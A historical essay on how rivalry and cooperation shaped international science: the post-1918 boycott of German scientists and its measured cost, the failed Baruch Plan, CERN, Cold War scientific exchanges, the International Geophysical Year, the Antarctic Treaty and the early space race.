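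International scientific congresses averaged about thirty a year in the fifteen years before the war. Many tried to settle physical units or the naming of plants, animals and chemicals. In 1893 the academies of Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Vienna formed a cartel, and in 1899 they agreed to bring in other countries. The resulting International Association of Academies eventually had 19 members, including academies in Paris, London and Washington. MacLeod regards the original cartel as a national interest group thinly disguised as a cosmopolitan one. German academies dominated the wider association through their votes and their language. The British still strongly supported the idea of an association, and the French tolerated it.

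National pride in science grew during the same decades. German scientists and their public treated discoveries, like economic or military success, as proof of the nation's greatness. Speakers at a Dutch scientific congress claimed that a patient and precise national character made the Dutch especially good at research. The Nobel Prizes, first awarded in 1901, made it easy to compare countries. Before the war, German scientists won more than 40% of the prizes in physics and chemistry, British scientists 20% and French scientists 15%.

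### Keeping score

Somsen (2008), in *A History of Universalism*, argues that the two trends belonged together. He builds on the historians Brigitte Schroeder-Gudehus, who wrote on the subject in 1966, and Paul Forman, who in 1973 compared international science around 1900 to the Olympic Games. Athletes meet there in friendship and also win medals for their countries. Somsen calls the scientific version "Olympic internationalism", and the argument for it has three steps:

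1. Nations treat scientific achievement as a sign of their greatness.
2. An achievement counts only if others recognise it by standards that the competitors share.
3. Shared standards and recognition require some form of international organisation.

If all three are right, countries must cooperate to some extent before they can compete in science at all.

Plenty of evidence supports the first step, although national pride in science had opponents. *Science and internationalism in Germany* (Wegener, 2009) describes a controversy after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 in which the cosmopolitan physiologists Hermann von Helmholtz and Emil du Bois-Reymond opposed the nationalists Eugen Dühring and Johann Zöllner. But the division was not sharp, since both physiologists had supported the movement for German unification in 1848.

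The second step is also convincing. A country can call its own chemists the best in the world, but people abroad don't have to believe it. The Nobel Prizes were credible partly because they came from Sweden, which was not one of the main contenders.

The third step is much weaker. Napoleon's government was already boasting of French scientific superiority in the early 1800s, and in 1830 the mathematician Charles Babbage wrote enviously of France in discussing the decline of science in England. Scientists founded 23 international unions between 1860 and 1899, long after this competition had started. Competitors had to be able to read each other's work and agree roughly on what counted as a discovery, but they could do that without a joint organisation. The Nobel Prizes did not depend on one either. In 1919, while Allied scientists were organising a boycott of Germany, the Swedish academy awarded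 prizes to the Germans Max Planck, Fritz Haber and Johannes Stark.

The argument also explains only part of the cooperation. Congresses and prizes let nations compare themselves, but geodesists and meteorologists pooled observations because their work made little sense without data from other countries, and governments wanted common units for trade.

Competition for scientific reputation also differs from rivalry between states. France and Germany went to war in 1870, before most of the unions existed, for reasons unrelated to science. Louis Pasteur returned an honorary degree from Bonn in protest at the shelling of Paris. The Olympic argument is therefore a reason to expect some common standards before a prestige race in science, in which states invest to be seen as superior, but not to expect scientific cooperation before political rivalry.

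### The break of 1914 and the boycott

In a letter printed in *The Times* on 1 August 1914, British scholars called war against Germany a sin against civilisation. The physicist J. J. Thomson was the first signatory. In October, 93 German intellectuals published an appeal "To the Civilised World!", in which they defended the German army's conduct and denied that it had committed crimes in Belgium, such as wilfully destroying the university library at Louvain. More than a dozen of them had won or would later win Nobel Prizes in science. The signatories included the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading figure in the peace movement who had hoped the free exchange of knowledge would help prevent war. Two weeks later, 3,000 German university teachers endorsed a declaration that Europe's culture depended on a German military victory.

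British and French scientists were patriots too, but in Somsen's view they were angry because the Germans seemed to deny established facts for the sake of their country, and so to break the rules of the Olympic game. The five academies of the Institut de France expelled 17 of their 35 German corresponding members in 1914 and 1915, while the Royal Society in London kept its German members throughout the war. In Berlin, Planck, who had signed the appeal, repeatedly persuaded his academy to put off retaliation.

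Attitudes hardened as the war went on and German scientists helped to develop poison gas. Émile Picard, the permanent secretary of the Paris academy, lost a son in the war, and in July 1917 he wrote that French scientists would shut their doors against the Germans. Arthur Schuster, the German-born secretary of the Royal Society, wanted membership of any new body to be independent of geopolitics. Allied scientists met in London and Paris in late 1918 and founded the International Research Council in Brussels in July 1919. The council grew out of a wartime body that had coordinated military research.

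The council and its unions for the separate disciplines excluded Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire. French and Belgian delegates insisted that new members need approval from three quarters of existing members, and the founders adopted this rule before admitting the neutral countries. The neutrals, who wanted the Germans back, therefore could not vote them in. Congresses under the council also barred the use of German.

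The boycott reached well beyond the council's own meetings. Nine of the 24 physicists at the first Solvay Conference, a small, selective gathering held in 1911, came from Germany and the countries that later fought on its side. No physicists from those countries attended in 1921 or 1924. The organisers did invite Albert Einstein, but he declined in 1924 because they had invited none of his German colleagues. In a 1940 article, the German author Kerkhof reported that the ban covered every international conference in 1919, about 85% in 1920 and about half in 1924 and 1925. He was writing in wartime Germany and denounced the Versailles "Diktat" in the same article, so his exact figures should be treated with some caution.

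In 1922 the Allied majority rejected a proposal by neutral countries to invite the excluded countries. By June 1926 only France, Belgium and Czechoslovakia still objected, and they gave way at the last moment so that the vote would be unanimous. Germany then refused the invitation. Haber complained that it had the same form as the one sent to Siam. He wrote that Germans knew they had lost the war and no longer led the world in politics or economics, but they still considered themselves among the leading scientific nations.

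The refusal had other causes besides wounded pride. Schroeder-Gudehus attributes it to an antidemocratic and nationalist group within German science that opposed the Weimar Republic. MacLeod adds that the inflation of 1922–23 had left German science short of money for international projects, and that no single academy could represent the whole country.

### Measuring the damage

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2017), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the war and boycott to estimate what scientists lose when they are cut off from foreign research. One measure was how long journals took to reach Harvard, based on the stamps librarians put on them when they arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war and about 500 days in 1917. It still took about 100 days in the early 1920s, but by 1927 it arrived almost as quickly as before the war. The British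 journal *Nature* never took more than about a month in the years they checked.

Iaria and colleagues then examined papers published between 1905 and 1930 in 160 leading journals. For each paper, they sorted references to work from the preceding five years into three groups by origin: the author's own country, other countries in the same wartime camp, and countries in the opposing camp. After 1914, the share going to the opposing camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share going to home research, which they describe as a decline of about 85% from the pre-war level.

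That percentage is easy to misread because the 0.22 includes a rise in citations to home research as well as a fall in citations to enemy research. The estimates imply that the opposing camp's share fell by roughly half, from about 26% to about 14%. The home share rose from about 60% to 70%, and the allied share rose slightly.

The economists tested whether scientists knew about enemy research but refused to cite it. They looked at citations to enemy papers published before the war, which a hostile author could have left out just as easily. These citations did not fall. The test does not rule out spite, since an author might cite an old classic and still ignore a living enemy. Together with the journal delays, however, it makes ignorance the more likely explanation.

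The economists also compared the titles of papers, using latent semantic analysis. This statistical method identifies words that tend to occur in similar contexts, so it can treat a title about "manifolds" as close to one about "topology" even if they share no words. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from each camp. The two camps had started to work on different things, or at least to approach them differently. Similarity to the opposing camp's papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from the home country. Similarity to allied countries' papers did not change significantly in the main estimates, and papers from neutral countries showed no such break.

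To test whether the divergence was harmful, the economists also compared scientists' output. They followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, and measured how much each one's field and country had relied before the war on the best foreign work, defined as the 1% of papers that later received the most citations. Among American biochemists, 32% of pre-war citations to such work went to the opposing camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% among American biologists. If losing access to German research did damage, biochemists should have suffered more than biologists after 1914.

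In simplified form, the model is:

papers per year = β₁(E × P) + β₂(A × P) + scientist effect + year effect + controls + error

E is a field's pre-war reliance on top research from the opposing camp, A is its reliance on top research from allied countries, and P equals 1 after 1914 and 0 before. The scientist effect removes lasting differences between scientists, and the year effect removes anything that affected everyone equally in a given year. β₁ shows whether the fields that had relied most on enemy research lost the most.

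The estimate implies that American biochemists published about 0.15 fewer papers a year relative to American biologists, a fall of 33%. The implied fall is 55% for Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, compared with a field that had drawn its top research only from home. When the economists defined the best work more loosely, as the top 3% or 5%, the effect was about half as large or less. Scientists who had relied more on enemy research also produced fewer papers that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in American patents.

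The main alternative explanation is that the war disrupted these fields in other ways. The result holds when the economists leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they control for war deaths and for fighting on a country's territory. Output in the exposed fields had also been improving relative to other fields until 1913, so the fall did not continue an earlier decline.

Because the design compares more exposed scientists with less exposed ones, it cannot give the total loss to science. It is also less certain that the break with the enemy in particular did the harm. Scientists who had relied on allied countries' research also lost output, though the loss was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.136 for the top 1%). The main output figures average over all the years after 1914, so they do not separate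 the boycott's effect from the war's. The year-by-year estimates show a sharp fall after 1913 and no recovery by 1930, several years after German journals were arriving normally. The exposed scientists may have fallen permanently behind, or something other than access may have been holding them back.

### Why victory did not bring cooperation

After the war ended in November 1918, the winners created a new scientific organisation and kept the losers out of it. Scientific relations did not recover soon, which suggests that a settled ranking is not enough to bring rivals together. Many Western institutions also excluded Russian ones as a sanction after 2022.

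One defence of the claim is that the war settled military rank but left scientific rank open. There is good evidence for this from the time. Haber drew the same distinction, and MacLeod argues that Allied leaders wanted to replace Germany's dominance in science with their own. On this reading, the boycott continued the rivalry in science after the fighting ended. But a defence that chooses which ranking matters only after the fact could explain away almost any failure to cooperate.

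A better defence is that rivals need agreed terms as well as a known ranking. The Allies imposed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, and most Germans rejected it. In October 1925, Germany negotiated the Locarno treaties, which confirmed its western borders. The research council lifted its exclusion eight months later, and Germany joined the League of Nations in September 1926. The sequence suggests that political reconciliation opened the way for scientific reconciliation. But pressure from neutral scientists had been weakening the boycott for several years, so Locarno probably finished a process that was already under way.

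Picard and his Belgian colleagues wanted to punish Germany, and victory gave them the power to do it. This differs from Fearon's bargaining model, in which both sides prefer a deal to no deal. There was also no country strong enough to overrule them, as hegemonic stability theory would require. When one side has a clear lead, it can decide whether to cooperate, so the outcome depends on whether the winner wants the loser back.

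The standoff persisted despite the damage to research, although in Fearon's model delays are shorter when they do more harm. The damage was spread across thousands of researchers, many of whom could not have known which German papers they were missing, while the officers of a few academies made the decisions. It was also unclear which side was losing more. Fox leaves that question open because many German scientists formed new ties with colleagues in Russia.

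Individual scientists returned before their institutions did. Five of the 30 participants at the 1927 Solvay Conference came from the formerly excluded countries, and in 1928 Germany sent the second-largest delegation to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna. The German academies turned down another invitation in 1931, when the research council became the International Council of Scientific Unions. Germany did not join until after the Second World War.

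## From atomic secrecy to shared research, 1945 to 1961

The victors of the Second World War let German scientists back into international research within a few years, but they had more trouble cooperating with each other. In August 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and over the following year American officials seriously discussed giving up that advantage before the Soviet Union could match it. This was a good opportunity to agree on terms before a race started, if rivals can do that.

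### What the Baruch Plan offered

Nobody knew how long the American monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought twenty was more likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Some early proposals started with science, much as functionalists would recommend. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a plan Bush drew up in November 1945. A United Nations agency would first spread the results of basic research. Inspections would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Each step would test the other side's good faith before the next,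 riskier one.

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a small group of consultants then worked out a more ambitious scheme and set it out in the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Atomic energy is dual-use, they reasoned, since the same uranium and many of the same plants can serve a power station or a bomb. Inspectors watching national plants would therefore have to guess at each government's intentions. The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country that operated such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. In Fearon's terms, the scheme would shorten the time needed to detect cheating.

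The consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants across many countries. If one state seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs, and nobody would gain much of a head start. The consultants also thought producers could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs but still good for power stations. This turned out not to be technically possible.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch toughened the report before taking it to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he demanded guaranteed punishment for violators that no great power could veto. He warned that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate,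 proposed taking the steps in the opposite order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban atomic weapons by treaty |
| American bombs | Destroyed or disposed of once controls and punishments are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who checks | The Authority, with free access to every country | A committee under the UN Security Council |
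| Who punishes | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country under its own laws; the veto stays |
| Who takes the early risk | The Soviet Union, which reveals its mines and plants while the United States keeps its bombs | The United States, which disarms before anyone can check on the Soviet Union |

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required it to reveal both at the beginning, after which the United States could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Inspectors might also find targets for an American attack or discover how weak the country was after the war. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

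The veto got most of the public attention but probably mattered less. If a major power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules were. Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee had sponsored the original report, made this criticism at the time.

Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show that both men followed the talks closely, according to the historian David Holloway's introduction to them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. But Molotov had suggested it because the Soviet position did not mention inspection and the Americans were exploiting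 the omission. Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable.

American support was weak too. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an Energy Department history, the United States was demobilising while large Soviet forces remained in Europe, and it would not surrender its atomic deterrent without controls it trusted. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made further progress impossible.

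### Could any terms have worked?

In his 1996 essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, James Chace argues that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement if Washington had followed Henry Stimson's advice. Stimson, the secretary of war, had thought of the bomb as a "master card" in dealings with Moscow, but changed his mind after Hiroshima and urged a direct approach to the Soviet government. Oppenheimer later made a similar complaint, that the United States had relied on UN committees instead of engaging Soviet leaders at the highest level. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

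Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko take the opposite view in their book *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. According to a 2009 review in Times Higher Education, they argue that news of Soviet atomic spying had made it political suicide for Truman to trust Moscow with such a scheme, and that neither state could accept even a 1% chance that the other would cheat. They also found no counterpart to Stimson in Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise say the failure had several causes, each enough to produce it.

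The pessimists have the better evidence. Stalin ordered his crash programme before Stimson made his proposal, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Gromyko was speaking from memory, and a government can start a weapons programme and still be willing to trade it away. But no known document shows Stalin considering such a trade.

Zaidi and Dafoe list changes to history that might have made agreement possible. For example, the Soviet Union could have accepted a junior position in the world, or it and the United States could have had equal atomic and conventional forces. Neither was true in 1946. The United States had an obvious lead in bombs, but Stalin expected to catch up and had a much larger army in Europe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars of AI policy use this history, cites work by Boudreaux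 arguing that the Soviets refused because they feared the plan would make American dominance permanent.

All this fits the view that a contest has to settle rank first, but only weakly supports it. Other items on the same list have little to do with rank, such as fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia, or leaders who worried more about an arms race. The Soviet Union also did not accept Baruch's terms once it had its own bombs. It left the talks in January 1950, and the UN dissolved the commission two years later. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much less demanding plan, "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would get help with nuclear power in return for safeguards on plants they ran themselves. Rydell observes in *Going for Baruch* that the consultants of 1946 had said this arrangement would not work.

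The nuclear arms race was probably already under way in 1946. Americans, who had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, thought the race still lay ahead, but Soviet scientists had been working at full speed on their own bomb for almost a year.

### CERN and American leadership

Allied scientists shut out their German colleagues for nearly eight years after the First World War, but after the Second, West Germany was a founding member of CERN, Europe's most important new laboratory. CERN was legally established in September 1954 with twelve member states, including France, Britain, Italy and Yugoslavia. Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on the German uranium project during the war, represented West Germany in the negotiations.

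In *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* (2006), the historian John Krige attributes much of this to the United States, arguing that American officials, scientists and foundations used their country's wealth and scientific lead to influence what Europeans studied and with whom. At a UNESCO conference in Florence in June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed that the organisation help European countries set up regional laboratories. CERN later built particle accelerators and did not work on nuclear reactors.

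On Krige's account, this division of subjects suited American policy. Accelerator physics was expensive and prestigious, and physicists could publish all of it. German physicists could take part without reviving a German nuclear programme, and Western Europe would grow stronger and closer to the United States. The United States also stood to gain from whatever CERN discovered, since it had more laboratories and companies able to use new knowledge than any other country. A country with a large lead has less reason to worry about relative gains from basic research. The United States was far more careful about reactors and the production of nuclear fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 had cut off even Britain, America's wartime partner in building the bomb.

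Europeans had their own good reasons for wanting the laboratory. No European country could easily afford an accelerator to match the American ones, and young physicists were leaving for the United States. The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a joint European research institution in December 1949, six months before Rabi spoke in Florence. Pierre Auger, a Frenchman at UNESCO, and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi did much to turn the idea into a plan. Niels Bohr in Copenhagen and James Chadwick in Britain preferred to build on existing institutes, but other Europeans outargued them. European governments paid for CERN, and the United States never joined.

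American help could allow others to take the lead. In 1952 physicists from the CERN project visited Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, where their hosts had just worked out a way to focus a particle beam with much smaller magnets. The visitors took the idea home and redesigned their main accelerator around it. That machine started up in November 1959, several months before Brookhaven's own.

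Krige does not claim that Washington dictated any of this. He describes American leadership as something European scientists and officials helped to build, often because it served their own plans. European initiative explains the laboratory's existence and much of its design, while American predominance helps to explain why a project including West Germany seemed safe so soon and why the founders limited it to accelerators.

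CERN is therefore a good example of cooperation after a contest. Germany had lost completely, and unlike in 1919, the strongest of the victors wanted it to take part again. But fear of the Soviet Union gave Western Europeans another reason to work together, so the settled result of the war doesn't fully explain CERN. The Soviet Union stayed outside CERN and in March 1956 founded a rival institute with other communist states at Dubna, north of Moscow, so rivalry between the blocs encouraged cooperation within each of them.

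### The opening after Stalin

Scientists from the two blocs had very little contact in Stalin's last years. Few foreigners other than diplomats and communists could enter the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists rarely got permission to leave. The United States put up barriers too. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, notes that laws passed in 1950 and 1952 let American officials deny or delay visas for many European scientists, and that Congress investigated the loyalty of researchers with federal grants.

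Stalin died in March 1953. In August 1955, more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva for a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which had grown out of Eisenhower's proposal. The Americans flew in and displayed a small working reactor. Soviet engineers described a power station that had been supplying electricity since 1954. Both governments released large amounts of research for the conference. Physicists could at last compare measurements they had made in secret, such as how readily different atomic nuclei absorb neutrons, and they found that the figures agreed closely.

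That agreement suggests one reason for the opening. A secret loses much of its value once the rival has discovered the same thing. By 1955 both countries had atomic bombs and had tested thermonuclear devices, so publishing basic data on fission gave away less than it would have in 1946. This is a limited form of the argument from parity, since it requires only that the two sides know roughly the same things, even if their arsenals are unequal.

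The change of leadership fits the timing better than equal knowledge does. Contacts barely grew in the three and a half years between the first Soviet bomb test and Stalin's death, but multiplied within about two years of his death. Equal knowledge may have made the conference less risky, but holding it required leaders who wanted contact.

The United States and the Soviet Union were still competing. Their exhibits in Geneva advertised two economic systems, and Krige argues in a separate 2006 article on Atoms for Peace that American officials also valued the conference as a chance to find out how good Soviet scientists were. At a second Geneva conference, in 1958, governments also released their research on nuclear fusion. Peaceful and military uses were hard to keep separate, and some countries that received help with civilian reactors later used what they had gained to make weapons, as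 India did for its 1974 test.

### Counting visitors

A regular programme of exchanges took longer to arrange. Western governments proposed one at a meeting of foreign ministers in October 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a package but was interested in some parts. American law was another obstacle because it required many Soviet visitors to be fingerprinted, which the Soviet government considered an insult. Congress allowed officials to waive the rule in 1957.

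The United States and the Soviet Union opened formal negotiations on exchanges in Washington in late October 1957, a few weeks after the launch of Sputnik. On 27 January 1958 William Lacy, Eisenhower's special assistant for East–West exchanges, and the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, signed an agreement covering science, technology, education, medicine, films and the performing arts. In 1959 the National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences added their own agreement, which let scientists from each country lecture, attend seminars and do research in the other.

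The Soviet government mainly wanted American technology and recognition as an equal from the exchanges, and the United States wanted to see inside a closed country and hoped that contact would gradually change it. Soviet students who went to America mostly studied science and engineering, while many of the Americans who went the other way studied Russian history and literature. Negotiators dealt with these differences partly by having each side send similar numbers of people for similar lengths of time. This did not make the benefits equal, but it gave both governments something to show critics at home.

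The two sides kept arguing over terms after the signing. The agreement called for "equality" in the film trade but did not define it. The Soviet negotiators wanted each country to buy as many films as it sold, but the American industry was producing more than four times as many films as the Soviet industry. The Americans offered to take five Soviet films for every eight American films the Soviets bought, and about seven months after talks began the two sides settled on seven for every ten.

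The agreement's short duration probably helped. It ran for two years at a time, so by Fearon's reasoning neither side had much to gain by holding out. It also did not need the Senate's approval, because it was an executive agreement. Although a short agreement is easy to cancel, the governments kept renewing this one, with interruptions, until the Soviet Union collapsed.

These dates fit poorly with the claim that cooperation needs a clear lead. The United States Studies Centre argues that American scientific dominance for most of the Cold War created the political space for engagement. Yet the Centre also describes Americans in the 1950s as worried that the Soviet Union had matched or overtaken them. The United States signed the exchange agreement when that worry was at its height, four days before its first satellite reached orbit. Success with Sputnik may have made Soviet leaders more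 confident about contact with the West, but it cannot explain why Nikita Khrushchev was already asking for an exchange agreement in the summer of 1957, before the launch.

Yale Richmond, an American diplomat who worked on the exchanges, makes the much larger claim in *Cultural Exchange and the Cold War* (2003) that they helped to end the conflict. His best example is Alexander Yakovlev, who spent a year at Columbia University as one of the first exchange students and later became Mikhail Gorbachev's closest adviser on reform. But Yakovlev went home a critic of American policy, and his years as ambassador to Canada may have influenced him more. Another member of his exchange group, Oleg Kalugin, was a KGB officer.

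### The International Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that rivalry has to come first. The American physicist Lloyd Berkner suggested it at a dinner party in Maryland in April 1950, as a successor to the international polar years of 1882–83 and 1932–33. The International Council of Scientific Unions adopted the proposal and widened it to the whole planet. From July 1957 to December 1958, a period of high solar activity, scientists from 67 countries made coordinated observations of the weather, the oceans, the ice, the Earth's magnetism and the upper atmosphere.

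The organisers kept politics out as far as they could by asking little of governments. Each country paid for its own programme, chose its own projects within a common plan, and sent its results to World Data Centers, which copied and exchanged them. One centre was in the United States, another was in the Soviet Union, and a third was divided among Western Europe, Japan and Australia. Because centres in different blocs held copies, no government could block access to the whole collection.

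In October 1954 the committee organising the International Geophysical Year met in Rome and recommended that countries consider launching satellites during the Year. The White House announced on 29 July 1955 that the United States would do so. Within days the Soviet physicist Leonid Sedov told reporters at a congress in Copenhagen that his country would launch one too. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, while scientists from both countries were in Washington for a conference on the rocket and satellite programme, and a space race followed.

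Cooperation came first in this field. A committee of scientists proposed the goal, and both governments announced their satellites as contributions to a shared project more than two years before the race became public. The governments then competed to reach the project's goal by the deadline it had set.

But the satellites also had a military history. Soviet engineers launched Sputnik on an intercontinental missile they had been developing to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American planners wanted a scientific satellite partly because it would fly over other countries without their permission. If no country objected, spy satellites could later do the same. The historian Walter McDougall set out this motive in *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), using a National Security Council policy paper from May 1955. So the Geophysical Year came before the space race but well after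 the start of the missile race that produced the rockets.

Military secrecy also limited what the scientists could share, especially as the work came closer to missile technology. The organisers had settled on a radio frequency of 108 megahertz for satellites, and the Americans built their tracking stations to receive it. Sputnik broadcast at 20 and 40 megahertz, so engineers had to adapt the stations in a hurry. Soviet delegates described their instruments and orbits but said little about their rockets.

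The International Geophysical Year still weakens the broader version of the rivalry-first view, because the two sides exchanged results on a very large scale when neither was clearly ahead, and continued to do so after the shock of Sputnik. A defender of the view can reply that such exchange is shallow and gives away little. That is true of weather records but less true of what happened in Antarctica.

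### Antarctica and the claims nobody settled

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing, recognised nobody else's claims and reserved the right to make their own. Occupying a place could help prove ownership, so a weather station was also legal evidence. Britain opened Antarctic post offices and appointed magistrates. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to rebuild a base.

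Scientists planning the International Geophysical Year met in Paris in July 1955 and agreed to leave political questions aside. Twelve countries then set up more than fifty stations in Antarctica under an informal understanding that the stations would not affect any territorial claim. The countries still competed with one another. The Soviet delegation wanted to build at the South Pole, but the Americans had already taken the site, so it accepted two remote places elsewhere in the interior.

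This truce was due to expire at the end of 1958, and the Soviet Union, which had built bases on land claimed by Australia, did not intend to leave. Scientific cooperation had therefore made the territorial problem more urgent. In May 1958 Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate a treaty. Diplomats from all twelve held about sixty preparatory meetings in Washington and signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It took effect on 23 June 1961.

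The treaty reserves the area south of 60° latitude for peaceful purposes and bans military bases and nuclear explosions there. It continues the freedom of research that scientists had enjoyed during the Geophysical Year and requires countries to share their plans and results. Article IV deals with the claims in four steps:

1. By signing, a country does not give up any claim it has made, or any basis it may have for making one.
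2. Signing does not commit a country to accepting or rejecting anybody else's claim.
3. Nothing that a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.
4. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

The third step matters most because, if a new station cannot improve a country's legal position, its rivals have no legal reason to oppose it or to build another one nearby. The first two steps let governments with incompatible positions sign the same text. Argentina and Britain can each say that the peninsula is theirs, and the United States can say that it belongs to nobody.

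The treaty's inspection terms were more surprising. Each of the original parties may send observers to any station in Antarctica at any time and photograph the area from the air. The Soviet Union had refused Baruch's inspectors in 1946 and Eisenhower's Open Skies in 1955, but it accepted both kinds of checking in Antarctica because it had almost nothing military to hide there and little to gain by cheating.

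The treaty also meets the test for cooperation that comes first better than anything else in this period. Its negotiated terms can be traced to the scientific work, since the text names the Geophysical Year and adopts its rules. Still, diplomats had the main legal idea before the scientists did. In 1948 the Chilean jurist Julio Escudero suggested freezing the claims for some years, and Paul Daniels, the chief American negotiator, later revived the proposal. The Geophysical Year showed that a freeze could work and created a deadline for making it permanent.

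The countries active in Antarctica agreed on where the rules applied, which activities were allowed, and that those activities could not be used to prove ownership of the land. They had tried an informal version of these terms before anyone signed the treaty. Rivals seem to need such terms before they will entrust much to each other, but here they could agree on them without settling who owned the land, which they still haven't done. Britain and Argentina fought a war over the Falkland Islands, north of the treaty area, in 1982, and both remained in the treaty.

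Antarctica was a favourable place to try this. Nobody lived there permanently, and in 1959 nobody knew of anything worth extracting. In the 1980s, governments became seriously interested in its minerals and spent six years negotiating rules for mining, but the rules never took effect because Australia and France refused to ratify them. In 1991 the treaty countries agreed to ban mining, which again let them avoid deciding who owned the minerals.

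## The space race and the joint missions that came after it, 1957 to 2026

Twelve governments agreed that nothing they built in Antarctica could strengthen a claim to own the land. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 similarly barred countries from acquiring any part of the Moon by landing on it or using it. But no agreement removed the prestige of getting there first. People around the world treated each launch as evidence of which country had the better engineers, and often of which had the better political system. The American and Soviet governments could exchange weather data without affecting that contest, but a joint flight would have meant sharing the credit.

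### Competing to be admired

Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, argues that the space race was a prestige race, in which states invest to be seen as superior, rather than an arms race, in which they respond to weapons that make them vulnerable. A country has prestige when everyone thinks that everyone else admires it, so an achievement brings no prestige if it is secret or if only specialists can understand it. The achievement also has to be rare, because people admire it less once many countries have done the same.

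Barnhart argues that a prestige race starts when a state just below the leader does something impressive in a field on which the leader's reputation rests. A race is most likely when the two are so close that people are unsure which is ahead. The leader is content with the status quo and reluctant to spend money, so it tends to respond late and then overspend.

American decisions after Sputnik fit this well. The satellite weighed 184 pounds and carried a radio transmitter but no scientific instruments. Soviet engineers built it in about a month, setting aside a more sophisticated design so they could launch first. American officials learned little from it about Soviet missiles, since Moscow had announced a successful long-range missile several weeks earlier. President Eisenhower said it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Yet he asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for missile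 programmes and admitted that two thirds of it was mainly to steady public opinion. He would have preferred to compete in fields where the United States already excelled, such as industry and farming, but the press and his Democratic opponents wanted a response in space.

President Kennedy was franker in private. In a meeting he recorded in November 1962, he told NASA's head, James Webb, that the United States had launched far more satellites than the Soviet Union and was ahead scientifically, but that nobody believed it. He mentioned a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford that was supposed to be the best in the world, but he could not remember what kind of instrument it was. He said he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviets could justify the cost of going to the Moon. The recording is unusually good evidence of his motive because he was arguing with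 his own officials and had no public audience to impress.

Musgrave and Nexon's *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* quotes the same recording to support a broader theory that a dominant power will pay for projects with little military or economic return when others begin to doubt its right to lead. Their other example is the fleets that China's Yongle emperor sent to the Indian Ocean from 1405. The emperor had usurped the throne, and foreign rulers who acknowledged him made him look more legitimate at home. Kennedy was more worried about allies and neutral countries. In an American government survey reported in October 1961, 78% of Britons thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space and 7% thought the United States was.

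Kennedy looked for the cheapest goal that would clearly demonstrate American superiority. His advisers told him that only a human landing on the Moon gave a good chance of winning, because it was so difficult that American industry would have time to make up for the Soviet head start in large rockets. Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 prices, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project. Kennedy's budget office listed NASA alongside defence and diplomacy.

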